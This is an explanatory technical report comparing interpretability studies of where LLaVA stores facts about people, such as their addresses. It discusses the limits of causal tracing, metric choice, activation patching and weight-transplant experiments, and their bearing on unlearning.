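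Bhutani and colleagues also measured how deep into the model the image tokens remain useful. They restored the hidden states of all image tokens, one layer at a time, and counted how many answers this recovered. In LLaVA, the share fell below half of its starting level at about layer 10. When they restored the text tokens instead, the share passed the halfway mark at about layer 9. By then, attention had evidently moved most of the image information the model needed into the text positions.

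Layers 7 to 10 fit this timing well, since what an MLP adds there can still affect the answer. Layers 13, 14, 15 and 18 don't fit it, although they are among the eight that Ko and colleagues selected. Faces may take longer to process than the objects and relations in Bhutani and colleagues' questions. The effects in these later layers may also be small, and simply larger than those in the layers that were not selected. Bhutani and colleagues counted complete recoveries of the answer, whereas $S$ also reflects slight increases in its probability.

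The number of layers restored together also matters. Meng and colleagues had to restore a run of neighbouring MLP layers to see a clear effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this approach with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, depending on the number of layers. One reason may be that the restored layers stop corrupted information from passing between them. Ko and colleagues avoided this by restoring one layer at a time, which makes their estimate of depth more precise. But restoring hundreds of positions together could inflate the effect in a similar way, and might partly explain why single layers showed an effect at all.

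### The choice of score

Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of metric can change the results of causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL with swapped names, they compared the total MLP effect at the last token of the name with that at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one.

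Ko and colleagues use log-probability, which makes components that reduce an answer's probability easier to detect than plain probability does. If the corrupted run gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.002, such a component can lower that probability by at most 0.002, which is easy to overlook, but it can lower the logarithm by much more.

But $S$ can rise without the model receiving any information about Oslo. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Lima" a probability of 0.6, and restoring a component only reduces this to 0.2. The total probability of all the other words rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so each word's probability doubles. "Oslo" goes from 0.002 to 0.004, and $S$ rises by 0.69. This rise would look like evidence that the component carries some of Forsberg's identity, although restoring it only removed some of Silva's.

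Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, because it is unaffected by components that raise the scores of all cities equally. It wouldn't help here, since it also rises when the score for "Lima" falls. They recommend computing several scores and checking the right and wrong answers separately. In the KAIST study, that would mean also scoring the answer that belongs to the substitute person.

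### One piece at a time

Restoring a component's activation can show that the component is enough to recover some of the answer, but not that the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two cases. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring either one has an effect. If the answer requires both, restoring only one does nothing, so the trace misses them. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run identifies components that the model needs, but misses components that can substitute for each other.

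Finding the duplicates helps someone who wants to delete a fact, but the trace can miss layers that matter. If the address depended on separate contributions from layers 5 and 9, both layers might look unimportant.

Measuring effects one layer at a time also doesn't show what happens when several layers change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching single components generally can't determine whether a component's effect stays the same after an earlier component changes. This matters for unlearning because Ko and colleagues' method trains eight MLP layers of LLaVA at once. The problem may be small. When Kadu and colleagues directly tested a well-known pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.6 per cent in the median run. MLP layers in LLaVA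 would need their own test, since the result for GPT-2 small may not apply to them.

### Carrying information and storing it

The most serious limitation is that restoring a layer's output can reinstate information that another layer supplied. Layer 10's output in the clean run depends on everything before it, including the vision encoder and the ten decoder layers below. Heimersheim and Nanda write that a patched component has "seen clean versions" of every earlier layer.

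Suppose, in a toy model, that only layer 8 stores Forsberg's and Silva's addresses. When it detects Forsberg's face, it adds 2 to the number in the stream that favours "Oslo". When it detects Silva's, it adds 2 to the number for "Lima". Layer 10 stores nothing about anyone, but adds twice the value of each city number it receives. The clean run, with Forsberg's face, therefore ends with 6 for Oslo, and the corrupted run, with Silva's, ends with 6 for Lima and 0 for Oslo.

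Restoring only layer 10's output adds back the 4 for Oslo that the layer computed in the clean run, so the totals are 4 for Oslo and 2 for Lima. The model switches to the right answer. Layer 10 would do the same for any person and any city, but this result makes it look like a place where the address is stored.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in general, so they transplant weights instead. In the toy example, moving layer 8's weights into a model that had never learned about Forsberg would transfer her address. Moving only layer 10's weights would add nothing, because the model would have no city number for that layer to amplify.

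## Why do other studies of the same model point to different layers?

Ko and colleagues traced the effect of a photograph to the MLPs in layers 7 to 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Other studies of the same model or its close relatives point to different layers. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) places the crucial MLPs in layers 1 to 4. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports that, until about layer 20, the image tokens still determine whom the model names. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports no early site at the image tokens of LLaVA models, only a later one at the end of the prompt.

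Two more studies used questions whose answers are visible in the picture. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) blocked attention between parts of the input to see when visual information moves. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model tells whether an object is present. Neither study tested stored facts, but both help show what happens to a photograph at each layer.

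| Study | Cue corrupted | Tokens restored or blocked | Component | Metric | Origin of the facts | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Photograph, swapped for another person's | All image tokens together | MLP, attention or hidden state | Summed log-probability of the answer | Fine-tuning on invented profiles with photographs | MLPs 7–12 |
| Basu and colleagues | Phrase that refers to the image; same photograph | One position at a time | MLP or attention | Probability of the answer | Pretraining | MLPs 1–4 |
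| Cohen and colleagues | Photograph, swapped for another entity's | All image tokens together | Hidden state | Which entity the model names | Pretraining | Switch at about 20 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Image tokens, with added noise | Image, question and last token, scored separately | MLP or attention, estimated from gradients | Change in the next-token probabilities | Pretraining | Middle to late, last token only |
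| Zhang and colleagues | None | Attention from question to image, and from last token to both | Attention, nine layers at a time | Relative change in the answer's probability | None needed | Image to question at 0–4 and about 10, of 40 |
| Li and colleagues | Photograph, with added noise | Seven groups of tokens | MLP, attention or hidden state | Share of the lost probability regained | None needed | Last-token attention in middle layers |

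### A trace that leaves the photograph alone

Basu and colleagues studied facts from pretraining. One of their examples is a photograph of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, with a question about "this place". In the slides for their talk, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), LLaVA gives "Antarctica" a probability of 0.86. For the corrupted run, they kept the photograph but replaced "this place" with "Paris city", and the probability fell to 0.003. Restoring a single MLP layer from layers 1 to 4 at the replaced phrase could bring the answer back.

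They asked Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, text versions of the same kind of question, naming the subject instead of showing a picture. They found a clear effect only when they restored five neighbouring layers at once, and it was in layers 4 to 7. They concluded that a multimodal model retrieves facts from earlier layers than a text model does.

Applying their method to Lena Forsberg shows why this need not conflict with the KAIST result. The method would change "Where does this person live?" to "Where does Marco Silva live?" and keep Forsberg's photograph. LLaVA puts the image tokens before the question, so changing the question can't affect their vectors. Restoring one of these vectors therefore replaces it with an identical one, and the indirect effect at the image tokens is exactly zero in every layer, however much the MLPs process Forsberg's face there.

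This trace can detect how the model processes the words "this person". Restoring those words in early layers makes the question refer to the picture again, and the model can still use the whole photograph to answer it. Layers 1 to 4 may simply be where LLaVA determines that the question requires the image.

Two of Basu and colleagues' results support this reading. On their slides, the highest restored probability is 0.86 for LLaVA, which matches the clean run for Vinson Massif, and 0.39 for the text model. One MLP layer is unlikely to supply a whole fact so completely, but it could plausibly redirect the model to a picture it already has. They also tested questions with a second, written clue, such as a film's year. When they corrupted that clue, they had to restore at least six layers at once, and the effect spread over early and middle layers, much as in a text model. The narrow, very early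 site therefore appeared only for the phrase that points to the picture.

Basu and colleagues have other evidence that more than pointing happens in these layers. They found that the last 36 or so image tokens contribute strongly to the phrase through the first attention layer, so some visual information reaches the phrase that early. They also got the model to give new answers by editing one early MLP layer, though such an edit can work on a layer that didn't store the original fact.

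Basu and colleagues had first tried the usual method, adding noise to the image tokens and the phrase, and recovered nothing, even when they restored ten layers at once. They suspected that noise on 576 tokens was too much to undo. But Li and colleagues obtained clear effects in the same model after adding noise to the whole photograph, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes tracing with noise on every image token, in four model families that include LLaVA. A likelier cause is that Basu and colleagues restored one position at a time, while Li and colleagues restored whole groups. A single clean token among 575 noisy ones could hardly restore the information about a mountain or a face.

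### How long the image tokens matter

Cohen and colleagues did change the photograph. They asked LLaVA to name the subject of a picture, and partway through they replaced the hidden states of all the image tokens with those from a picture of something else. If the states for a photograph of LeBron James are replaced with those for the Spotify logo at layer 14, for example, the model answers "Spotify". When the replacement happened at or before that layer, the model named the new subject in every case. At about layer 20 the answers shifted abruptly toward the original subject, and after layer 25 the replacement made no difference.

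The rest of the model finishes extracting information from the image tokens at layer 20, but the model may recognise the subject in an earlier layer. Hidden states carry forward what earlier layers added, so the switch would still come at layer 20 even if MLPs in layers 7 to 12 did all the processing needed to recognise a face.

Their second experiment is closer to the KAIST trace. They froze the image tokens from a chosen layer up to layer 20, so that neither attention nor MLPs could change them, but the text could still attend to them. LLaVA named more subjects correctly with each extra layer of processing before the freeze. It needed about 13 layers to catch up with two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a related model built on Llama 3.1, which needed four to ten fewer. One of those versions still named almost half of its subjects when the image tokens were frozen from the start, so its vision encoder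 must already have done much of the recognising.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming therefore depends on processing at the image tokens in layers up to about 13. This agrees well with layers 7 to 12, and the evidence comes from real people, landmarks, logos and paintings that the model learned about in pretraining. But Cohen and colleagues were testing recognition. If the same layers account for both results, the MLPs that Ko and colleagues found may be identifying Forsberg, and her address may come from somewhere else.

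Visual information leaves the image tokens well before layer 20 when the question is easier. Zhang and colleagues asked questions such as whether a door was to the left or the right of a bed. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Blocking attention from the question to the image in layers 0 to 4 cut the probability of the answer by about 60 per cent. Blocking it around layer 10 cut the probability by about 21 per cent for four of the six kinds of question, and by less for the other two. The information transferred early came mainly from parts of the picture that the question wasn't about, while the information transferred later came mainly from the relevant objects. In the 7B model, less information from the rest of the picture moved in the early stage.

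So a general impression of the scene seems to reach the question first, followed by the details. A person's identity may come later still, though this varies. Cohen and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the image tokens in the lowest layers, extending the block one layer at a time. LLaVA still recognised LeBron James with the first ten or so layers blocked. With about 19 blocked, it instead described a man in a yellow shirt and a red hat. With a picture of Donald Trump, it lost the name when only five layers were blocked.

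The studies largely agree on the last step. Ko and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Venhoff and colleagues all found that attention at the last token matters in the middle or later layers. Basu and colleagues singled out layers 16 and 17, and Li and colleagues saw attention to the relevant objects rise sharply at about layer 15. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing different stages of one process: processing the phrase that refers to the picture, processing the image tokens, and transferring the result to the end of the prompt.

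### The two-hop problem

LLaVA also retrieves stored facts about a person less reliably from a photograph than from the person's name. To measure this, Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictures of well-known subjects, nearly two-thirds of them celebrities, with at least two factual questions about each. For each model, they kept only the subjects it could identify from the picture. This filter matters because recognition failures account for 76.3 per cent of the errors that *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) counted in four newer models. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 925 subjects and correctly answered 27.6 per cent of the questions about them from the picture and 45.3 per cent from the name. For the 294 celebrities among them, the figures were 34.2 and 54.3 per cent.

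To answer a question about Robin Williams's wife from a picture of him, the model has to make two hops, first recognising him and then recalling who he married. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the first hop uses so many layers that too few remain for the second. They noticed that models asked for someone's spouse or parent often named the person in the picture instead, as if they had completed only the first hop.

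Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap a little differently. In a text model, the early MLP layers retrieve facts about a named subject. In LLaVA, they argue, the subject's identity emerges only after the image tokens have passed those layers, too late for them to retrieve the facts. They compared 14 multimodal models with their text-only versions on 1,000 questions each, again excluding subjects the model didn't recognise. Eleven did worse from pictures than their text-only versions did from text. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19 per cent, against 30 per cent for Llama-2-7B-chat, which they treat as its text-only version. But LLaVA-1.5 was built on Vicuna, so part of that difference may have nothing to do with pictures. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing LLaVA with itself.

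To test their account, Venhoff and colleagues collected questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its text model got right. They recorded the outputs of the text model's early MLPs at the subject's name and inserted them into LLaVA's early layers. Across three LLaVA models, this recovered 35 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 16 per cent when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

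The 35 per cent figure probably overstates the support for the account. The researchers chose the position where they estimated the insertion would push LLaVA hardest towards the text model's answer, and they reported the best of several ranges of layers. The inserted outputs also came from a run in which the model had read the subject's name, so they could have helped by identifying the subject, supplying the fact, or both.

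A third figure is harder to reconcile with the idea that identity simply arrives too late. The researchers also copied the image tokens from later layers of LLaVA back into earlier ones, so that the early MLPs could process a subject the model had already partly recognised. This recovered only 13 per cent, no better than the random insertions. Perhaps recognition was still incomplete in the layers they copied from, or perhaps the early MLPs can't use the image tokens' representation of a face. The second possibility has some support, since Venhoff and colleagues found that the projector's output vectors are almost at right angles to the vectors for words.

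Cohen and colleagues report a result that casts doubt on both explanations. In the LLaVA-MORE models, they compared subjects that the model could recognise from nearly unprocessed image tokens with subjects that needed more layers. Early recognition should have left more layers for recall, but the gap between text and picture was slightly larger for the early group, at 0.182 against 0.154 in one version and 0.183 against 0.170 in the other. They suggest that the identity may be present at the image tokens early but not reach the question until the middle layers.

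### The missing early site

One disagreement remains, between Ko and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues. Both examined the same kind of component at the same tokens of the same model, but Venhoff and colleagues found activity only at the last token, in the middle-to-late layers. Their method can detect an early site, since it found one at the image tokens in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, like the one that text models have at a name.

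That method, attribution patching, is rougher than causal tracing, however. It estimates all the effects from one clean and one corrupted run instead of restoring each component in turn. The researchers measured how far the corrupted run's probabilities for the next token had moved from the clean run's, using a standard measure called the KL divergence, $L$. For each component they then calculated

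$$a = \left|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_d}\left(h_d^{\text{clean}} - h_d^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\right|$$

Here $h_d$ is the $d$-th number in the component's output, and the derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes when that number changes slightly. Suppose the output has two numbers, with derivatives of 0.5 and −0.2, and restoring the component would change them by −2 and 1. The products sum to −1.2, so restoring the component should reduce $L$ by about 1.2, which is its score. This estimate would be exact if $L$ changed linearly with the output. An MLP that switches on only when its input is nearly clean could have a large effect when restored and still get a low score.

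The noise is also a weakness, particularly for this model. Venhoff and colleagues wanted enough noise to bring $L$ close to 2, so that the answer would be wrong but the output still coherent. They tried ten strengths for each model, but only the two weakest gave usable numbers with LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they chose the weaker. Ko and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping photographs instead.

Venhoff and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the subject from the model's internal vectors. In LLaVA models the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. The LLaVA result is weaker independent support than it looks, because the probes read the question tokens. If the model recognised a face at the image tokens by layer 10, and attention passed the identity to the question tokens at layer 16, the probes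 would still do poorly until the middle-to-late layers. The pictures also came from 50 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images of objects and animals, so the probes tested categories rather than individual people.

The experiment that held image tokens fixed is also evidence against a complete absence, because it showed that LLaVA-1.5-7B needs to process the image tokens for many layers to recognise even subjects it knows from pretraining. Each layer's share of this work may be too small to stand out in Venhoff and colleagues' plots, whereas fixing the tokens removes the work of many layers at once. Still, a difference in sensitivity doesn't fully explain why one study finds its largest MLP effect where the other finds no site.

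### Facts learned together with photographs

Another difference between the two studies, which could matter more, is that Ko and colleagues traced facts the model had learned by fine-tuning on photographs. When the training data pairs Forsberg's face with "Oslo", fine-tuning can strengthen any route from one to the other. The shortest might be an MLP that responds to her image tokens and adds something that favours "Oslo", without the model first working out her name.

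LLaVA had less opportunity to form such a shortcut for Robin Williams, because its decoder had learned most of its facts about celebrities from text before it received any image tokens. To recall those facts from a photograph, the model must first identify the person in a form that the mechanisms learned from text can use, which is the two-hop problem. If this explanation is correct, both studies could be right about the facts they traced, since invented people would have an early-to-middle site at the image tokens and celebrities would not.

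Ko and colleagues' scores give some support to the idea that fine-tuning tied the facts directly to the photographs. On a subset of the benchmark, their profile-tuned LLaVA answered 69 per cent of image questions about the people in the retain set correctly, but only 36 per cent of name questions. In PopVQA, accuracy was higher with names. One would expect a reversal this large if the facts were tied to the photographs, whereas a model that had to get from Forsberg's face to her name and only then to her address should not do better with the face. The comparison is loose, because the image and name questions may not be equally hard, and GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers, counted any overlap with the correct facts as correct.

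The separation between the bands for faces and names fits as well. So does *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025). It describes models that were trained on either pictures or written descriptions of invented people, then tested with the other form. Prompting a model to recall what it had learned in the training form did not significantly change how much carried over. What a model learns about a person from one kind of cue may therefore stay partly tied to that cue. However, the models in these tests only had to name the person.

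Qwen2.5-VL-7B could support either side. It has an early site for pretrained facts, and Venhoff and colleagues point to its training on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data. That training may have stored many facts together with pictures, or it may have taught the model to turn pictures into a form its existing MLPs could process.

The main objection to this explanation is that recognition alone could produce the KAIST result, since the trace also picks up layers that only help to identify a face. If so, the band at layers 7 to 12 should appear for celebrities too, and a flaw in Venhoff and colleagues' method would explain why they didn't find it.

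A first test would be to run Ko and colleagues' trace unchanged on celebrities LLaVA knew before the fine-tuning. PopVQA should provide about 200 correct answers to trace, given 294 recognised celebrities, at least two questions each and an accuracy of 34.2 per cent. If the band appeared at full strength, the origin of the facts could not explain the disagreement. If it didn't, the origin could still be the explanation, but so could other differences between celebrities and invented people. For instance, celebrities appear far more often in the model's training data, and in many different photographs.

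The deciding experiment would therefore use only invented people, randomly assigned to two groups. For the first group, researchers would fine-tune LLaVA on photographs paired with facts, as they do now. For the second, they would train it to name the person in each photograph and, separately, to answer questions about the written name, so that no photograph appeared with an address. They would then trace how the model answers "Where does this person live?" from photographs in both groups, with "Who is this?" as a control.

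If fine-tuning ties facts directly to photographs, restoring the MLPs at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 should recover much more of the address in the first group than in the second. If those layers only recognise faces, the results should be similar for both groups, and the same layers should matter just as much for the question about the name. The model might answer so badly for the second group that swapping photographs hardly changed the score, leaving no effect to trace. The researchers would then have to train the model for longer on both steps for that group, and check that it could name each person and answer from each name before comparing the maps.

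## Does moving the weights move the knowledge?

Causal tracing can't distinguish a layer that stores Lena Forsberg's address from one that passes it on, but a weight transplant can. An experimenter copies a few layers from the profile-tuned model into the base model, then gives the modified model her photograph. The copied layers work on the base model's own activations, with none carried over from a correct run. If "Oslo" becomes more probable for Forsberg in particular, the copied weights must hold at least part of the link between her and the city.

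The test needs a model that lacks the fact, so it works better for invented people than for celebrities, because the base model already has facts about celebrities from pretraining. It is also better at showing that weights store a fact than at showing that they don't. For example, layer 10 might produce "Oslo" only in response to a signal that layer 8 learned to add during fine-tuning. Copying layer 10 alone would leave out that signal, so the model would not produce "Oslo" even though the copied weights store it.

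### From grafting to dynamic grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced the method under the name of grafting. They combined the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$, with the weights after it, $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$, by means of a mask $\gamma$ that contains a 0 or a 1 for each weight:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

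If a model had three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) before fine-tuning and (1.1, 2.6, 2.9) after it, the mask (0, 1, 0) would give (1.0, 2.6, 3.0).

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text model, on tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, and then searched for a small set of weights that preserved the new skill. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 per cent of the total, into the original model recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying the weights that had changed most worked much less well for sets this small.

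The training method affected how concentrated the skill was. The tiny grafts existed after training with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, only if the researchers penalized the total change in the weights. They also found that a model can learn a task in different parameters from the ones where ordinary fine-tuning puts it. Training only RoBERTa's bias terms, the constants added inside each layer, taught it these tasks about as well as training all its parameters. But copying only the biases from an ordinarily fine-tuned model transferred little of the skill.

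A graft of this kind applies to the whole input, so it can't show at which token the copied weights have their effect. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) therefore switched between fine-tuned and base weights from token to token. Their model might use fine-tuned weights for "Brad Pitt", base weights for "starred in a movie", and fine-tuned weights again for "with". Later tokens attend to the representations computed at earlier tokens, whichever weights produced them.

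### Two routes to a new fact

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four text models of one to three billion parameters on 1,000 invented facts about pairs of people appearing in a film together, each worded in about ten ways. They updated all the weights rather than using LoRA. Then they gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens.

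Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly the full performance. Using them everywhere else instead left performance about where it was before fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues call the processing at the name "enrichment", as Geva and colleagues did, and the processing at the last token "recall". In some cases, either process was enough by itself. The success of recall alone is surprising because it means the upper layers could find the co-star from a representation of Brad Pitt produced by weights that lacked the new fact.

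Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. The early site described above therefore warrants some caution, since much of the evidence for it comes from GPT-2 XL.

To find the components behind recall, Nief and colleagues had to separate the facts from the general skill of answering such prompts. They used a known weakness of language models. A model that has only read "Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete the sentence when Hartnett's name comes first, so a model trained on one order of names learns the task but not the reversed facts. They trained a second model on both orders and copied its components into the one-order model at the last token.

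Copying the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers together with the attention output matrix, $O$, recovered most of the performance. This matrix converts what the attention heads have gathered from other positions into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. Leaving out $O$ lowered top-five accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama 3. Nief and colleagues suggest that $O$ learns to add something to the stream that triggers recall in the final MLPs.

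They also built a hybrid of three models. At the last token, $O$ and the MLPs in the upper half of the layers came from a model trained on the tested facts. The other attention weights, at both the name and the last token, came from a model trained on the task but not on these facts, and everything else came from the original model. The hybrid still reached 63 per cent top-five accuracy for Gemma and 34 per cent for Llama 3. Every weight trained on the tested facts was in the upper half of the layers, so late layers can store facts as well as deliver them.

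The films were mostly synthetic, but Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. The name and the last token together were again enough for nearly full performance, although each worked less well alone.

### The transplant in LLaVA

Ko and colleagues used a simpler version that copies whole layers and keeps them in place for every token. They took either the MLP weights or the attention weights of layers 0 to $N$ from the profile-tuned LLaVA, put them into the base model, and measured how much the score $S$ of the correct answer rose, averaged over the forget set:

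$$\Delta(m,N) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{transplant}(m,N)} - S_{\text{base}}\big]$$

Here $m$ is the kind of weight, MLP or attention. When $m$ is MLP and $N$ is 10, the model has profile-tuned MLPs in its lowest eleven layers and base weights everywhere else. Because the profile-tuned model was fine-tuned with LoRA, copying a matrix is equivalent to enabling its adapter.

Copying the MLP weights alone produced 79 per cent of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying the attention weights alone produced 58 per cent. Ko and colleagues also calculated what each additional MLP layer contributed, $\Delta(\text{MLP},N) - \Delta(\text{MLP},N-1)$. The contribution rose through layers 4 to 7, was highest in layers 8 to 15, and then declined. They conclude that the model stores identity chiefly in MLP weights, in the layers that causal tracing had pointed to, and they report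 a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The depths agree well. The traced band for photographs was layers 7 to 12, and six of the eight layers that Ko and colleagues chose to edit lie between 8 and 15. Three of those, layers 13 to 15, were outside the traced band, so the transplant gives some support for choosing them that the tracing did not. But all of this comes from one fine-tuning run, and another run with a different random seed might distribute the facts somewhat differently.

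The gain shows that the MLPs store part of what the model learned in fine-tuning, which tracing couldn't show. It is less clear how much they store and in which layers.

### What 79 and 58 per cent imply

The two figures add up to 137 per cent, so they can't be the sizes of two separate stores. If copying everything gains 100 points, copying the attention weights alone gains 58, and adding the MLPs gains the other 42. In the opposite order, the MLPs gain 79 and attention adds 21. Each kind of weight therefore gains 37 more points when it is copied first than when it is copied second.

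One way to divide the total fairly is to average each component's contribution over the two orders, which gives its Shapley value in game theory. The MLPs get (79 + 42) / 2, or about 60 points, and attention gets (58 + 21) / 2, or about 40. The MLPs still have the larger share, but "chiefly" seems a little strong for a 60–40 split.

The 37 points need not be facts that the model stores twice. $S$ is a logarithm, so the first increases in a small probability count for a lot. Take the earlier example, in which the base model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.02 and the profile-tuned model 0.5, and suppose that Ko and colleagues' percentages held exactly for this one token:

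| Weights copied | Probability of "Oslo" | Gain in $S$ | Share of the gain in $S$ | Share of the gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| MLPs | 0.25 | 2.54 | 79% | 49% |
| Attention | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% | 23% |
| Both | 0.50 | 3.22 | 100% | 100% |

Measured by probability, the two shares add up to only 72 per cent, which looks like cooperation between the MLPs and attention. On the other scale, the same results look like duplication. The MLPs do more than attention on both scales, so that finding doesn't depend on which scale is used.

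The attention figure matters for deletion in any case. If fine-tuning changed only the decoder's attention and MLP weights, resetting every MLP in the profile-tuned model to its base weights would leave the model with transplanted attention, which keeps 58 per cent of the gain in $S$. In the example, "Oslo" would still be more than six times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. An unlearning method that edits only MLPs may suppress the answer further by training them to counteract what attention adds, without removing attention's contribution.

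### The order of the layers

The gain per layer has a similar problem, because Ko and colleagues always added layers from the bottom up. For example, a decoder with two layers might have learned Forsberg's address in either of two ways.

In the first, both layers have learned to favour "Oslo" in response to her face. Copying either layer alone raises the probability of "Oslo" from 0.02 to 0.4, and copying both raises it to 0.5. In the second, the lower layer has learned to mark her face with a signal, and the upper layer has learned to turn that signal into "Oslo". Copying either layer alone leaves the probability at 0.02, while copying both raises it to 0.5. The table shows how much of the gain in $S$ is attributed to each layer.

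| What the layers learned | Lower layer, copied first | Upper layer, copied second | Upper layer, copied first | Lower layer, copied second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the fact | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 0.22 |
| A chain of two steps | 0 | 3.22 | 0 | 3.22 |

When two layers each hold a copy of a fact, the earlier layer gets nearly all the credit, but when the two layers form a chain, the later one does, even though neither works without the other.

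The peak in layers 8 to 15 could therefore mean that those MLPs store most of what the model learned about each person, or that they complete chains that start in lower layers. The decline after layer 15 could mean that the upper MLPs store little, or that they store second copies, which can add little once the lower layers have raised the score. The results also don't rule out that different facts are stored in different ways.

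The easiest check would be to add layers from the top down. If the gain still peaked in layers 8 to 15, the order would be very unlikely to be the cause. Copying one layer at a time would show each layer's effect on its own, but it would miss chains. Combining the results would reveal more than any single test, because a layer that stores a second copy should have a large effect when copied alone and a small one when added to the layers below it, while a layer that completes a chain should show the opposite.

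The reverse transplant starts from the profile-tuned model, resets one layer or a band of layers to base weights, and measures how far $S$ falls. It tests whether the model needs those layers, which is closer to what someone must know to delete a fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues ran a related test on edited facts. They trained a single mask over the edited MLP weights, and it reversed 80 per cent of the edits used to train it and more than 70 per cent of others. A study of LLaVA could also test on unseen cases, by choosing the layers with one group of people and resetting them for another. But the editing methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, write their changes into MLP weights by design, so this result is not evidence that ordinary training stores facts there.

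### Facts and phrasing

A transplant can also raise $S$ without moving any fact about Forsberg. MLLMU-Bench often gives its reference answers as full sentences, such as "The person currently resides in Munich, Germany." Fine-tuning on 500 profiles teaches LLaVA this phrasing as well as the facts. $S$ covers every token of the answer, so transplanting the phrasing alone can raise it.

Suppose the base model gives the words "The person currently resides in" a combined probability of 0.05, and the profile-tuned model gives them 0.9. This difference alone would raise $S$ by 2.89 for anyone in the benchmark, nearly as much as the 3.22 from "Oslo". Causal tracing mostly avoids this problem because its clean and corrupted runs use the same model, which has learned the phrasing in both cases.

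It is unknown how much phrasing contributes to the 79 and 58 per cent. A simple correction would be to give the transplanted model Forsberg's photograph and score the sentence with Silva's city as well as the one with "Oslo". A rise for both cities reflects what the model learned about answering, while any additional rise for "Oslo" reflects what it learned about Forsberg. A more thorough version would fine-tune a second LLaVA on the 475 people in the retain set and use it as the recipient. That model would already be trained to answer, so the transplant would only have to supply the missing people. Nief and colleagues' task model uses the same idea.

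The correction might well strengthen Ko and colleagues' case. In the hybrid experiment, attention weights other than $O$ could come from a model that had never seen the tested facts. If LLaVA resembles Gemma and Llama 3 in this respect, much of attention's 58 per cent may reflect skill at the task rather than knowledge of the facts, and the MLPs' share of the facts themselves would be larger than 60 per cent.

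### Where the adapters were

A more basic objection is that LoRA training can only put new facts into matrices that have adapters. The MLP transplant would have shown no gain if only the attention matrices had adapters, and it would have recovered 100 per cent if only the MLPs had them.

Ko and colleagues don't say which matrices had adapters when they made the profile-tuned model. The adapters probably covered the attention and MLP parts of every decoder layer, as they did for the unlearning methods that Ko and colleagues compare with their own. The transplant shows that both attention and MLP weights changed, since otherwise one of the gains would have been zero, but it doesn't show that every attention matrix changed.

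If rank-8 adapters covered all seven matrices in each of LLaVA's decoder layers, one can count their parameters. An adapter on a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $8(d+k)$ of them:

| Part of one layer | Matrices | Size of each | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 | 4,096 by 4,096 | 262,144 |
| MLP | 3 | 4,096 by 11,008 | 362,496 |

The MLPs would then hold 58 per cent of the adapter parameters. This figure is the report's own calculation, not the KAIST study's. It is very close to the 60 per cent that the MLPs contribute, averaged over both orders. So the result is about what one would expect if fine-tuning had spread the facts evenly over the parameters it could change, with no special role for MLPs. If the adapters had covered all the MLPs but only the query and value matrices in attention, the MLPs would hold 73 per cent of the parameters and contribute less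 than their share.

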